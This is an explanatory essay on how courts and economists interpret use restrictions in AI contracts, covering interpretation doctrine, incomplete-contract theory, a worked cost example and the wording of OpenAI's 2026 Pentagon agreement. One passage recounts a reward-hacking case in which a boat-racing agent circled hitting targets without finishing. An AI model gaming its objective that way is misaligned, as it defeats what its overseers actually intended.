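# How the wording of AI usage restrictions in contracts shapes what is actually permitted

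## How courts decide what a use restriction means

A use restriction is a term in a contract or licence that forbids or limits certain uses of an AI system. Developers write these terms to prevent uses they object to, such as fraud or tracking individuals, and customers accept them to get access. The wording matters because customers may generally use the system in any way the term does not cover. For example, changing a ban on "surveillance" to a ban on "unlawful surveillance" allows the customer to carry out any surveillance that the law permits.

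Use restrictions appear in different kinds of documents. Governments and other large customers negotiate a contract and can bargain over single words. Most customers instead click through standard terms of service, which usually refer to a separate acceptable-use policy that lists the forbidden uses and that the provider can update. Developers who let anyone download a model attach a public licence, which raises the further question of whether a user who ignores a restriction infringes copyright or only breaks a promise.

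Judges apply ordinary contract law to AI use restrictions. In the United States, this is mostly state law, with a separate body of federal decisions for contracts with federal agencies. The leading cases concern turbines, land and frozen poultry, but little of their reasoning depends on the subject matter. A judge starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in context, then asks whether the term is ambiguous, meaning that it has more than one reasonable reading. If it is, the judge turns to extrinsic evidence, which is evidence from outside the text, such as drafts, emails and trade usage. Courts disagree about how strictly to follow that order.

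### Ordinary meaning and the test for ambiguity

Under the California Code, the words of a contract have their "ordinary and popular sense" unless the parties used them technically or usage has given them a special meaning. Other states have much the same rule. This rule leaves room for argument in an AI contract, because engineers use words like "training" and "autonomous" more precisely than other people do.

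Courts often settle what a disputed word means by looking at the rest of the contract. IBM rented two buildings in Poughkeepsie, New York, and buried a chemical waste tank in the ground outside. The tank leaked, and the landlord sued because IBM had promised to return the "premises" in good order. Judge Ciparick (2005), in *South Rd. Assoc., LLC v International Bus. Machs. Corp*, held for New York's highest court that "premises" meant only the space inside the buildings. The parties had defined the word by a floor plan, and elsewhere in the lease they had listed the land, the parking lot and the building separately. One clause banned signs on the land and the outer walls but allowed them on the doors to the premises. These separate mentions would have been pointless if "premises" had included the land.

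A term does not become ambiguous because the parties now disagree about it. Judge Abdus-Salaam, writing for the same court in *Ellington v. EMI Music* (2014), asked whether the language was "susceptible of two reasonable interpretations". Silence does not meet that test, as a case reported by the New York Appellate Digest (2025) shows. The dispute was over a release, a document in which a plaintiff gives up claims. The form's space for anything the plaintiff wanted to exclude was blank. The trial court and a dissenting appeal judge concluded that the plaintiff's lawyer had left it blank by mistake, but the majority said that an ambiguity "never arises out of what is not written at all". A provider who forgot to list a use among the forbidden ones could expect the same answer from a New York court. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and the next section covers who decides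 what happens in them.

### New York and California

The usual illustration of New York's approach is a failed land sale. In 1986 an investor agreed to buy two acres on Long Island for $750,000 while a lawsuit over the land was pending. The parties added a paragraph under which "either party" could cancel if the suit had not ended by June 1, 1987. The suit was still pending on that date, and the owners cancelled the next day, although the investor still wanted to buy. The investor's vice-president swore that the paragraph was meant only to protect the investor, and the owners did not dispute it.

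In *W.W.W. Associates, Inc. v. Giancontieri*, Judge Kaye (1990) refused to consider this evidence because the words "either party" were clear. The parties had given other rights to the buyer alone in neighbouring paragraphs, so they knew how to write a one-sided right. The sellers, who were lending the buyer $500,000 of the price, also had a plausible reason to want a way to cancel. Kaye held that outside evidence cannot create an ambiguity in a document that is complete and clear on its face. Ciparick applied the same rule to IBM, holding that the company's conduct on the site, including its clean-up of the pollution, could not make a clear word ambiguous.

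California's best-known case reaches the opposite result. A contractor agreed to replace the metal cover of a steam turbine for Pacific Gas and Electric and to "indemnify" the utility against all loss from injury to property. The cover fell and damaged the turbine's rotor, and repairs cost $25,144.51. The contractor offered admissions by the utility's agents and evidence of how the two companies had behaved under similar contracts to prove that both sides had meant the clause to cover only third parties' property. The trial judge remarked that this was classic language for third-party claims, but found that its plain meaning also covered the utility's turbine and excluded the evidence.

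In *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co.* (1968), Chief Justice Traynor reversed a ruling that rested on plain meaning. He argued that a judge who relies on plain meaning alone is relying on the judge's own linguistic habits, which the parties may not have shared. Earlier California courts had accepted evidence that "ton" in a lease meant 2,240 pounds, not the statutory 2,000, and that "north" in a mining contract meant magnetic north. The judge must therefore make a preliminary review of all credible evidence of what the parties intended, then decide whether the words are "reasonably susceptible" of the meaning a party proposes. If they are not, the judge excludes the evidence, because California law still bars using outside evidence to add to or contradict a written contract.

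California and New York do differ, but these two cases exaggerate the difference. Traynor added in a footnote that the trial judge would have been wrong even under the stricter rule, because statutes and dictionaries give "indemnify" two senses. And a California judge might not have found "either party" reasonably susceptible of meaning "the buyer". Other states are even harder to classify, since, as Cunningham (2018) pointed out in *Contract Interpretation 2.0*, scholars have classified the same state laws in exactly opposite ways. It is safest to draft a use restriction as if a New York judge will interpret it, because such a judge may never consider what the sales team promised about permitted uses unless the contract includes it.

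### Unspoken intentions

Both approaches look for the intention the parties expressed, not what one of them privately had in mind. The standard statement of this principle is in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges widely cite but need not follow. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints the relevant sections with their official comments.

Under Section 201, if both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs, even if an outsider would read the term differently. If they attached different meanings, one party's meaning governs when the other knew or had reason to know of it and the first party had no such notice of the other's meaning. If neither had better notice than the other, neither is bound by the other's meaning, and they may not have reached an agreement at all.

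A provider may believe that its ban on "weapons development" covers logistics software for an army, but a court will give that belief no weight if the provider never told the customer and the customer had no other reason to know. The provider can easily avoid this problem by writing to the customer before they sign to explain what it takes the words to cover. A customer who reads the letter and signs without objecting will find it hard to argue for a narrower meaning later, at least before a judge who is willing to consider the letter.

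Courts can also consider how the parties behave after signing. Under section 202, when one side performs repeatedly and the other knows about it and has a chance to object but does not, judges give that course of performance great weight. If a provider watches a customer run the same kind of query for a year without objecting, its silence is therefore evidence that the restriction allows those queries. In New York, however, the judge must find an ambiguity before considering this evidence.

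### Rules for choosing between readings

When a term still has two plausible readings, judges apply a set of preferences. The one that matters most is the preference for giving every term some effect, which decided the dispute over the IBM lease. According to the comments in Open Casebook, the presumption against superfluous words is very strong when experts carefully drafted a contract for a particular transaction. It is weaker for standard forms, which often include provisions that overlap or were meant for somebody else. Acceptable-use policies are standard forms, and many are long lists of overlapping items. A customer who argues that "surveillance" must mean something different from "tracking" because both words appear in the list therefore has a weaker argument than they would under a negotiated contract.

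Section 203 also gives specific terms more weight than general ones, on the theory that people pay closer attention when they write something exact. Where possible, a judge treats the specific term as an exception to the general one. Separately negotiated terms also outweigh standard terms. For example, if an agency's contract has a negotiated line that permits "analysis of satellite images of border areas" and the provider's standard policy forbids "monitoring of persons", the negotiated line probably prevails for the border images, and the policy still governs everything else. Parties who do not want to depend on these rules can add an order-of-precedence clause, which states which document prevails.

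When a term has more than one reasonable meaning, section 206 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* also favours the one that "operates against the party who supplies the words". Since providers write their own policies, this rule tends to narrow an unclear ban in the customer's favour. But in *Lamps Plus, Inc. v. Varela* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts described it as a last resort for cases where the ordinary methods of interpretation have failed to reveal what the parties intended. The rule rests on fairness between strong and weak parties, and its application may depend on how sophisticated they were and how much they negotiated the text. It is therefore more likely to help a consumer than a defence ministry with its own lawyers.

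In contracts with the US government, a contractor must ask about any obvious ("patent") ambiguity in the agency's draft before bidding. A contractor who doesn't ask risks having the agency's reading prevail. If the ambiguity is latent, meaning that a reasonable contractor could have missed it, the ordinary rule of interpreting ambiguity against the drafter applies, and the contractor's reasonable interpretation prevails.

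The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most disputes over federal contracts, applied this duty to ask about obvious ambiguities in April 2026. Korte Construction had won a contract of about $72.8 million at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. The specification required it to extend the "base wide chilled water" piping to a new hangar, but the base had no such system. Korte treated the line as a mistake and did not ask about it. When the Army later deleted the work and took back $493,639, Korte objected that the contract had never required it. Judge Linn (2026), in *Korte Construction Co. v. Secretary of the Army*, rejected this argument for two reasons. Korte's reading gave no meaning to an express requirement, and a reading that forces a bidder to ignore part of the specification is a classic sign of a patent, or obvious, ambiguity. The opinion does not bind later panels, but it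 applies settled rules. An AI company that notices a vague use clause in an agency's draft and stays silent, hoping to argue about it later, could lose for the same reason.

### What is chicken?

*Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (1960), a federal trial in New York, shows how these steps fit together when a single undefined word is in dispute. In May 1957 a Swiss company bought frozen "chicken" in two sizes from a New York exporter. The larger birds, of two and a half to three pounds, were stewing chicken. The buyer had wanted young birds for broiling and frying, and sued. Judge Friendly first found the word ambiguous on its own, because dictionaries gave both meanings, and then moved from the contract's text to evidence outside it.

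The buyer argued that the smaller birds had to be young, because old birds do not come in that size, and that the larger ones must therefore be young too. Friendly was not persuaded, because a merchant could fill an order for apples of two sizes with two kinds of apple. During negotiations, the buyer's cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken", supposedly because the German *Huhn* includes stewing birds and "chicken" does not. But the seller's officer testified that when he asked the buyer's go-between what kind the buyer wanted, the go-between answered "any kind of chickens".

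The buyer then tried to prove a trade usage. Because the seller was new to the poultry business, the buyer had to show either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that it was so well established that anyone would be presumed to know it. The witnesses contradicted each other, and one who testified that "chicken" meant a broiler wrote "broiler" in his own orders whenever he wanted one.

The contract's grading term and price also helped the seller. The contract called for "Grade A, Government Inspected" birds, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. Friendly thought there was merit in the argument that the parties had therefore adopted the regulations' definitions. The buyer had also offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when broilers of that weight cost 35 to 37 cents, so a seller supplying broilers would have lost money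 on every pound.

The buyer lost because it had the burden of proving that "chicken" had the narrower sense and did not meet it, not because Friendly found that the word means any chicken. The seller's private belief that stewing birds would satisfy the contract counted only because it matched an objective meaning found in dictionaries, the regulations and at least part of the trade. Similarly, a provider who sues over a customer's use normally has to prove that the restriction covers it, so if the wording is still unclear after all the evidence is in, the provider loses.

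### Bringing another document into the contract

Incorporation by reference makes another text, such as a statute or an acceptable-use policy, part of a contract by naming it. Much of the law of AI use restrictions depends on this because the list of forbidden uses is often outside the contract itself. Merely mentioning the other text may not be enough to incorporate it.

The leading federal case on incorporating outside documents into a contract arose from a software lease. A reseller, later part of Northrop Grumman, had an Army employee sign a letter declaring a networking program "essential" to certain Army systems. The lease recorded only that the government had provided "required information relative to the essential use of the software". The program worked badly and the Army did not renew. Northrop sued for $570,000, arguing that the letter was a warranty and formed part of the contract.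 In *Northrop Grumman Info. Tech., Inc. v. United States*, Chief Judge Michel (2008) applied a two-part test. The contract must identify the outside document explicitly or at least precisely, and it must make clear that it is incorporating the document rather than acknowledging it as background. The lease failed both parts. "Required information" could have meant the letter or many other communications, and a statement that one side had provided information is not a promise to be bound by it. Michel wrote that no particular wording is required, but that parties can avoid the dispute with a phrase such as "is hereby incorporated by reference" plus the document's title and date.

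A vendor's terms can fail to become part of a contract even when the signed form identifies the document that contains them. In 2020 Beacon Point Associates quoted the Department of Veterans Affairs a price for a surgical navigation system, on terms that obliged the government to renew whenever it had the money. The vendor also emailed that its terms "needs to be part of the contract". The signed form identified the quote by number and date and accepted it "as to items:", but the space that followed was blank. Judge Hughes (2025), in *Beacon Point Associates LLC v. DVA*, held that the form identified the quote well enough but did not incorporate it, and that the emails could not make up for this. Hughes contrasted an earlier case in which a vendor's terms did become part of the contract because the parties had written that those terms "will apply to all operations". An AI provider whose policy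 appears in a government order only as a link or a title risks the same result as Beacon Point.

Even when a policy is validly part of the contract, someone has to decide which version applies. A fixed reference points to a law or policy as it stood on a given date, while a moving reference points to it as it stands whenever someone applies the contract. For statutes, the California Supreme Court set out that state's default in *Swenson v. File* (1970). Laws in force at signing become part of the agreement even if it doesn't mention them, but later laws do not unless the wording clearly shows that the parties wanted them included. A new statute still binds the customer as a statute, but breaking it may not breach the contract. If a law is loosened, the old limit may survive as a contract term, which matters for OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, discussed below.

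New York judges read other open-ended words in a similar way. Duke Ellington's 1961 publishing agreement referred to the publisher and "any other affiliate". Decades later, the publisher began routing foreign sales through its own affiliates, which kept half the income, and Ellington's grandson argued that their share should be included in the income to be divided. Abdus-Salaam held that "affiliate" meant the affiliates that existed in 1961, because the parties had used no forward-looking language. By analogy, a contract that incorporates "Provider's Acceptable Use Policy" without mentioning updates probably fixes the policy as it stood at signing. Adding "as updated from time to time" lets the provider tighten or relax the restriction without asking the customer.

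### A ban on "mass surveillance", step by step

A hypothetical contract includes the clause "Customer shall not use the system for mass surveillance" but doesn't define "mass surveillance." The customer, a city police department, buys phone-location records for the whole city from a data broker and asks the system to list every phone that was near any of five protests. The provider sues for breach.

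Both sides can argue from ordinary meaning. The provider argues that searching a whole city's movements is mass surveillance, no matter who gathered the records. The department answers that surveillance means watching people, that the broker did the watching, and that the system returned only a few hundred phones. The rest of the contract may settle the question. If another clause forbids the customer to "collect or analyse" medical records, the department can argue, much as Kaye did from the neighbouring paragraphs in the land sale, that the parties wrote "analyse" when they meant it. The provider's best reply relies on the rule that every term should have some effect. A system that only processes data cannot watch anybody, so a ban limited to collection would forbid almost nothing. The department might answer that the system could still run on live camera feeds, which such a ban would cover.

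Most judges, in New York as well as California, would probably call this ambiguous and admit the evidence. Suppose it shows that the provider's first draft read "mass surveillance, including analysis of purchased data", that the department struck out the last five words and explained why, and that the provider then signed. The provider therefore knew what the department meant, and under section 201 the department's meaning prevails. An internal memo recording that the provider's founders always considered bulk purchases to be surveillance would not help, because nobody showed it to the department. The case would be closer if the draft had never included those five words. The provider could call privacy scholars to testify that the term is used more broadly, but it would have the same difficulty as the poultry buyer in proving that the other party knew of that usage or must have known.

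If the evidence is evenly balanced, the department wins, because the provider has the burden of proof. If the provider also wrote the clause, the rule that ambiguity is read against the drafter favors the department too, though less strongly where lawyers for both sides negotiated the contract. If the customer were a federal agency that had written the clause itself, the provider could use that rule against the agency, but only if the ambiguity was latent. A provider that saw the problem and signed without asking about it would be in Korte's position.

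A better clause would have prevented most of this dispute for the provider: "Customer shall not use the system to collect, search or analyse location records of people it does not individually suspect of a crime, whether or not it bought those records." The department could still argue about what "individually suspect" means, but no longer about who did the watching.

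## Why contracts leave uses undecided, and who then decides

A ban on using an AI system to search location records does not stop a police department from using it to pick protesters out of photographs. The provider can add photographs to the ban, but the department may later obtain a kind of record that neither side had thought of when they signed. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and in the 1980s they built a formal theory of incomplete contracts to explain why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Much of the theory concerns who decides when the contract doesn't cover a situation. Customers and providers face the same question whenever somebody finds a new use for an AI system.

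### Why nobody lists every use

A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons economists and lawyers have given for why real contracts fall short of this. The obvious reasons are that people overlook some situations, and that for others they decide a term would cost more to work out and write than it is worth. General-purpose AI systems make both problems worse. A company that rents out a crane knows roughly what the customer will do with it, whereas a language model's customer can put the model to a new use by typing a new request.

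Other gaps are deliberate. The parties may prefer to renegotiate once they know more, or to leave the point to a court that will know what happened. Sometimes one party keeps quiet to avoid giving away information. An agency that plans to use a model to choose whom to question at the border might not ask whether the policy permits it, since the question would reveal the plan and could prompt a ban. Parties who disagree about a use may leave it out because they would otherwise have no deal. More careful drafting will not close these gaps, because at least one party wants them.

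### What the parties know and what they can prove

Both parties may know what happened and still be unable to prove it to a court. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) started this literature with a model of two managers who can each see how much effort the other has put into the business. Neither can prove it to a judge, so they cannot make payment depend on it. Economists call such effort observable but not verifiable. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) quotes a later example from Hart about his own book. Anyone could read the book and judge its quality, but neither Hart nor Oxford University Press could easily have proved that it met an agreed standard, so his royalties depended on sales.

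A provider can write a use restriction around a customer's purpose or around an action that its logs may record. To enforce a ban on using a system "to intimidate journalists", the provider has to prove a purpose that it may only suspect. A breach is much easier to prove if the contract instead bans uploading lists of journalists' names, but that ban also catches a newspaper updating its staff directory and misses a customer who describes the journalists without naming them.

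Scott and Triantis object that economists have treated verifiability as all or nothing. Courts learn the facts only through evidence from two self-interested parties, and in a civil case they just have to decide which account is more likely. Most facts can therefore be proved to some degree and at some cost. On this view, a ban on intimidating journalists is still worth having, but enforcing it is expensive and the result is uncertain. The parties can also change their chances of winning in advance by agreeing who bears the burden of proof. For example, a provider that would normally have to prove a breach could instead require the customer to keep records of its uses and prove from them that it complied.

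### Who decides about the missing uses

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Hart put the central question as "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" He and Grossman had called this right the residual control right and argued that it belongs to whoever owns the asset. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher later wants a second print run and the contract doesn't cover one, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

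Who starts with the right matters, even though the parties can always renegotiate, because people invest before they know how the bargaining will go. Hart's lecture describes a power station that locates next to a coal mine. Their contract fixes the quantity and price of coal but cannot anticipate every impurity. Ten years later ash turns out to be the problem, and the mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because the power station has no good alternative. Economists call this hold-up. A power station that expects it may build somewhere else, even if coal then costs more to transport.

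*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) uses a numerical example to show how control over an asset affects investment. A chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to the yacht's one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will have to share the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. An equal split gives the chef 80, so learning the cuisine isn't worthwhile. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and drops out of the bargaining. The chef then gets 120 and learns the cuisine. But whoever loses control has less reason to invest. Under this theory, control should therefore go to the party whose investments matter more to the joint result and are harder to write into a contract.

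An AI provider usually owns the model, so under Grossman and Hart's rule it keeps every right that it has not given away. The wording of the licence determines which rights those are. If the licence covers only "processing insurance claims", the provider still decides about every other use. If it instead lets the customer "use the system" except for ten listed purposes, the provider has given away every use but those ten. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* describes an owner as free to use an asset in any way "not inconsistent with a prior contract, custom, or any law". A customer with the second kind of licence has nearly the same freedom for as long as the licence lasts. The Pentagon has demanded "all lawful uses", which would give it that freedom without any listed exceptions.

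Hart and Moore also defined residual control more narrowly, as the power to exclude others from the asset. This definition fits AI well. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer whose use it dislikes, although it may have to pay damages if the contract allowed the use. Once the customer has its own copy of the model, the provider can only sue. The same restriction is therefore worth more to a provider that hosts the model.

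### Precise rules and broad standards

The provider and customer can also leave fewer gaps by writing broader terms. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a judge settles afterwards. "Do not identify people from images of their faces" is a rule, and "do not invade privacy unreasonably" is a standard.

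A rule takes more work to write than a standard, and it usually covers too much or too little. The rule about faces would stop a hospital from identifying an unconscious patient, but it would allow a customer to identify people by the way they walk. A standard avoids both mistakes if the judge applies it well, but its results are harder to predict and courts must do more work to apply it. Kaplow therefore favoured rules for situations that come up often, because lawmakers only have to write a rule once. The same argument applies to a provider's acceptable-use policy, which may govern millions of customers. Detailed bans make sense for common abuses such as fraud, and a general phrase may be enough for rare ones.

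Scott and Triantis applied this reasoning to contracts. Parties who write a precise term spend more at the front end, when they draft it, while those who write a vague term face higher costs at the back end if they end up in court. Under a vague term, a court first has to choose what counts as evidence of compliance. When the brewer Falstaff bought a rival's brand, it promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. After a lawsuit followed, the judge measured those efforts against the sales of two brewers of similar size in the same region. The parties could have named those two brewers in the contract, but leaving them out saved drafting work.

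Precise terms can fail when circumstances change. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a crude oil price listed in a trade publication. After the 1970s oil crisis, government regulation stopped the listed price from tracking the market, and the court refused to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have added "any other appropriate index". A ban on a named technique, such as "facial recognition software", could fail in the same way if a general-purpose model can identify faces without such software.

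Businesses constantly use vague terms in contracts, although economic theory had predicted that they would avoid them because courts cannot verify them. Of 24,965 contracts in a University of Missouri database, 17% contained a "best efforts" term and 53% used the word "reasonable" in some term. Scott and Triantis explain that the parties know their own business better at signing, but a court later knows what happened. A vague standard works best when the right answer depends on later events and those events become clear before the customer has to act. A customer that must build a product before anyone knows how a court will apply the standard has good reason to insist on a list of uses instead.

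### Default rules

When the parties to a contract don't address a point, the law often supplies a term, called a default rule. The usual advice to courts is to choose the term that most parties would have wanted, because this saves most people the trouble of writing it. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* that courts should sometimes instead choose a term that the better-informed party dislikes, to give that party a reason to speak up and bargain for a different one. Their best-known example is an English case from 1854, in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits that the carrier had no reason to foresee. Under this rule, a mill owner who wants full protection has to tell the carrier how much is at stake.

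Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, pointed out that for some gaps in a contract, such as a missing price, no term is best for both parties together, because the term only divides the gains between them. He proposed filling these gaps with terms that favour the party with more bargaining power, since that party would have negotiated such terms anyway.

These proposals lead to different results when a contract doesn't list an AI use. A court that followed Ben-Shahar might side with a large government buyer, at least if it saw the dispute as one over how to divide the gains. Ayres and Gertner's argument supports a default in the provider's favour, because the customer knows its own plans and such a default would make it disclose them. In practice, a US court that finds a broad licence and no ban on the use will probably let the customer go ahead, so parties who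 want a different default have to write it into the contract.

### Applications to AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 paper is now mainly of historical interest for contracts, because it concerns the training of AI systems, not the terms on which companies sell them, and it predates today's general-purpose models. The paper compared a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behavior during training. OpenAI, for example, had rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around hitting targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that reward functions, like contracts, inevitably leave out some of what their writers intend.

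Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew their main proposal from law. If a worker's contract pays only for moving boxes and a vase is in the way, the worker will walk around it, knowing that courts and customs add an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. They conjectured that any robust solution would have to let AI systems draw on outside norms as the worker does. They also admitted that norms vary, since nobody may care about the vase if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment.

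This limit matters for use restrictions. A court can confidently supply the missing term about vases because almost everyone agrees on it. But people disagree about whether the police should analyse location data they have bought, so a provider that objects to this use cannot count on a court to add the ban.

The paper also uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (the ability to enforce the decision). A provider may have the formal right to forbid a use but be unable to detect it, for instance because the customer runs the system on a closed network. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes a related split for AI agents that act through a user's account on an online platform. The user remains the account holder, but the platform controls how the agent may operate, which may determine how much the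 user's right matters in practice.

### A list or a standard: an invented example

Suppose a provider licenses a system to an insurer for a year. The figures are invented. The provider foresees one harmful use, guessing applicants' health from recorded phone calls, and puts the chance that the insurer will try it at 30%. It also sees a 20% chance that the insurer will discover a harmful use nobody has thought of. Either use would cost the provider $500,000 in lost business, and the contract sets damages at that amount. A lawsuit costs each side $100,000, which neither can recover.

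The provider can spend $40,000 on writing a detailed list of banned uses. It would then have a 90% chance of proving a breach of the list, but the list would not cover the unforeseen use. Or it can spend $10,000 on writing "no use that harms applicants unreasonably" and have a 60% chance of proving a breach, whether or not it foresaw the use. If the insurer goes ahead whatever the contract says, the provider's expected costs are as follows.

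| | List of banned uses | General standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Foreseen use | 0.3 × ($100,000 + 0.1 × $500,000) = $45,000 | 0.3 × ($100,000 + 0.4 × $500,000) = $90,000 |
| Unforeseen use | 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000 | 0.2 × ($100,000 + 0.4 × $500,000) = $60,000 |
| Total | $185,000 | $160,000 |

The standard is cheaper by $25,000. The list would be cheaper if the chance of an unforeseen use were below 7.5%, or if the chance of proving a breach of the standard were below 50%. If the provider added the standard to the end of the list for another $5,000, its expected cost would fall to $150,000. That assumes the court gives the standard its full meaning, but courts often limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things similar to the listed items.

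The table leaves out deterrence. Suppose each use would earn the insurer $350,000. Under the standard, the insurer expects to pay $400,000 if it goes ahead (60% of the damages plus its own legal costs), so it avoids both uses and the provider pays only the $10,000 for drafting. Under the list, the insurer avoids only the foreseen use, and the provider's cost is $140,000.

If the chance of proving a breach of the standard falls from 60% to 40%, the insurer expects to lose only $300,000 and goes ahead with both uses. The standard then costs the provider $210,000. A modest change in the strength of the evidence is enough to make the standard the worse choice, though it was much the better one at 60%. Scott and Triantis add that an uncertain standard can make people too cautious. The insurer might give up harmless uses for fear of a lawsuit, and would then pay less for the system.

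### Forbidden unless allowed

The provider could instead write, "Customer may use the system only to process claims and to answer letters from policyholders." The provider then decides whether to allow the unforeseen use. The insurer would pay up to $350,000 for permission, but the provider refuses because the use would cost it $500,000. Under the list of bans, the insurer decided, and the provider would have had to pay it to stop, $425,000 if they split the gain from stopping equally. With free bargaining, the harmful use does not happen under either wording, but the new wording saves the provider that payment. The insurer must also ask first, whereas under the list the provider might not have heard of the use until the damage was done.

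The reversed default gives the insurer less flexibility. Suppose the unforeseen use is harmless, such as searching old files for duplicate claims, and is worth $350,000 to the insurer but costs the provider $20,000. Under the list of bans, the insurer can go ahead without asking. Under the reversed default, it needs the provider's permission. If they split the $330,000 gain equally, the insurer pays a fee of $185,000 and keeps $165,000. If it first had to spend $200,000 preparing the files, it would not bother, although the two companies together would have gained $130,000. It could ask for permission before spending the money, but only if it already knew exactly what it would need.

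*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for personal data. If the firm holding the data decides about unforeseen uses, it may exploit them at other people's expense. But the people described in the data may tire of consent requests or refuse by default if they have to decide.

The reversed default also makes breaches easier to prove. The provider only has to show that the insurer used the AI for something other than processing claims or answering letters, not that the use was harmful. This advantage disappears if the permitted purpose is as broad as "business operations", because the customer then decides which uses qualify.

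Neither default gives a say to the applicants, whose health the insurer wants to guess. In the example, the provider refuses permission because it would lose $500,000 in business. If the public were less attentive and the provider would lose only $100,000, it would sell permission to the insurer, however much the applicants suffered. A "forbidden unless allowed" clause therefore protects outsiders only to the extent that the provider cares about them or expects to lose money by harming them.

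### When one party can amend the policy

A list of bans is much more attractive to a provider that can update its acceptable-use policy on its own. If the provider in the example could ban the unforeseen use after suffering only a quarter of the loss, and the insurer then stopped, the expected cost of that use would fall from $100,000 to $25,000. The list would then cost $110,000 in total, compared with $160,000 for the standard in the same table. The contract still allows the insurer to do anything the list does not forbid, but in practice the insurer decides about a new use only until the provider notices it and can ban it.

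The power to amend also covers uses that both sides had in mind when they signed. Once the insurer has spent $200,000 preparing its files, the provider could ban the search for duplicate claims and offer an exception for $185,000. The insurer would accept, because otherwise it would get nothing for the money already spent, but it would end up $35,000 worse off than if it had never started. American contract law requires good faith in performance, which may rule out an amendment made only to extract a fee, but the insurer would have to prove the provider's motive. A customer is safer insisting that the contract refer to a fixed version of the policy or list the uses that no update may remove. A right to leave with a refund helps less, because it would not return the $200,000.

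A provider can use the same power to relax a ban, for example to win a large customer, and the people it protected have no right to object. If a contract permits whatever the customer's internal rules allow, the customer can also widen its own permission by rewriting those rules. A government agency is in a similar position when the contract's limits change with the law, because the government that buys the system can also change the law.

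## OpenAI's Pentagon contract: permission for "all lawful purposes"

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon (the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense) for use on classified networks. The Pentagon writes many of the rules that set the contract's limits, so the main question is whether those limits change when the Pentagon changes its rules.

The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had just refused to drop two prohibitions from its own contract. OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi. Many users sided with Anthropic, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI published details of the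 contract under that pressure.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes two paragraphs of the contract and lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The quoted terms prohibit less than the red lines do, but OpenAI published only excerpts, and a term elsewhere in the contract could change how a court reads them.

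### The general permission

The first sentence of OpenAI's contract language lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon decides on any use that the law doesn't prohibit. thezvi calls such explicit wording highly unusual for a defence contract.

The permission for "all lawful purposes" continues with "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld, who founded the company Virgil Law, argue that these words impose almost no limit. They say that "applicable law" repeats "lawful", that the department sets its own operational requirements, and that it could probably set the safety protocols too.

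If the department had just relaxed a protocol, OpenAI could argue that the new version is not yet "well-established" and that the old one may still apply. This would be easier to argue if the department had a settled practice, but a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that officials do not think Pentagon AI projects always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

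### The weapons clause

OpenAI's red line on weapons rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is narrower. It says only that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", and only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The word "independently" lets the system propose targets for an officer to approve, and few people would say that crosses the red line. The wording may also allow a weapon that picks its own targets while an officer watches and can stop it. Pentagon policy classes such a weapon as autonomous, but the department could argue that a supervised system isn't directing the weapon independently.

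The second limit matters more, because the clause requires human control only where some other rule already does. Howard and Versweyveld conclude that it adds nothing significant to "all lawful purposes". That is slightly too strong, since a use that breaks department policy might be lawful and still breach the contract. But this gives OpenAI little protection, because the department can "change its own policies whenever it wants", as Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI put it in a comment Howard and Versweyveld quote.

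The rest of the sentence likewise forbids the system to take over other high-stakes decisions only if they "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". For example, the system could refuse someone a security clearance if no law or policy required a person to approve the refusal.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

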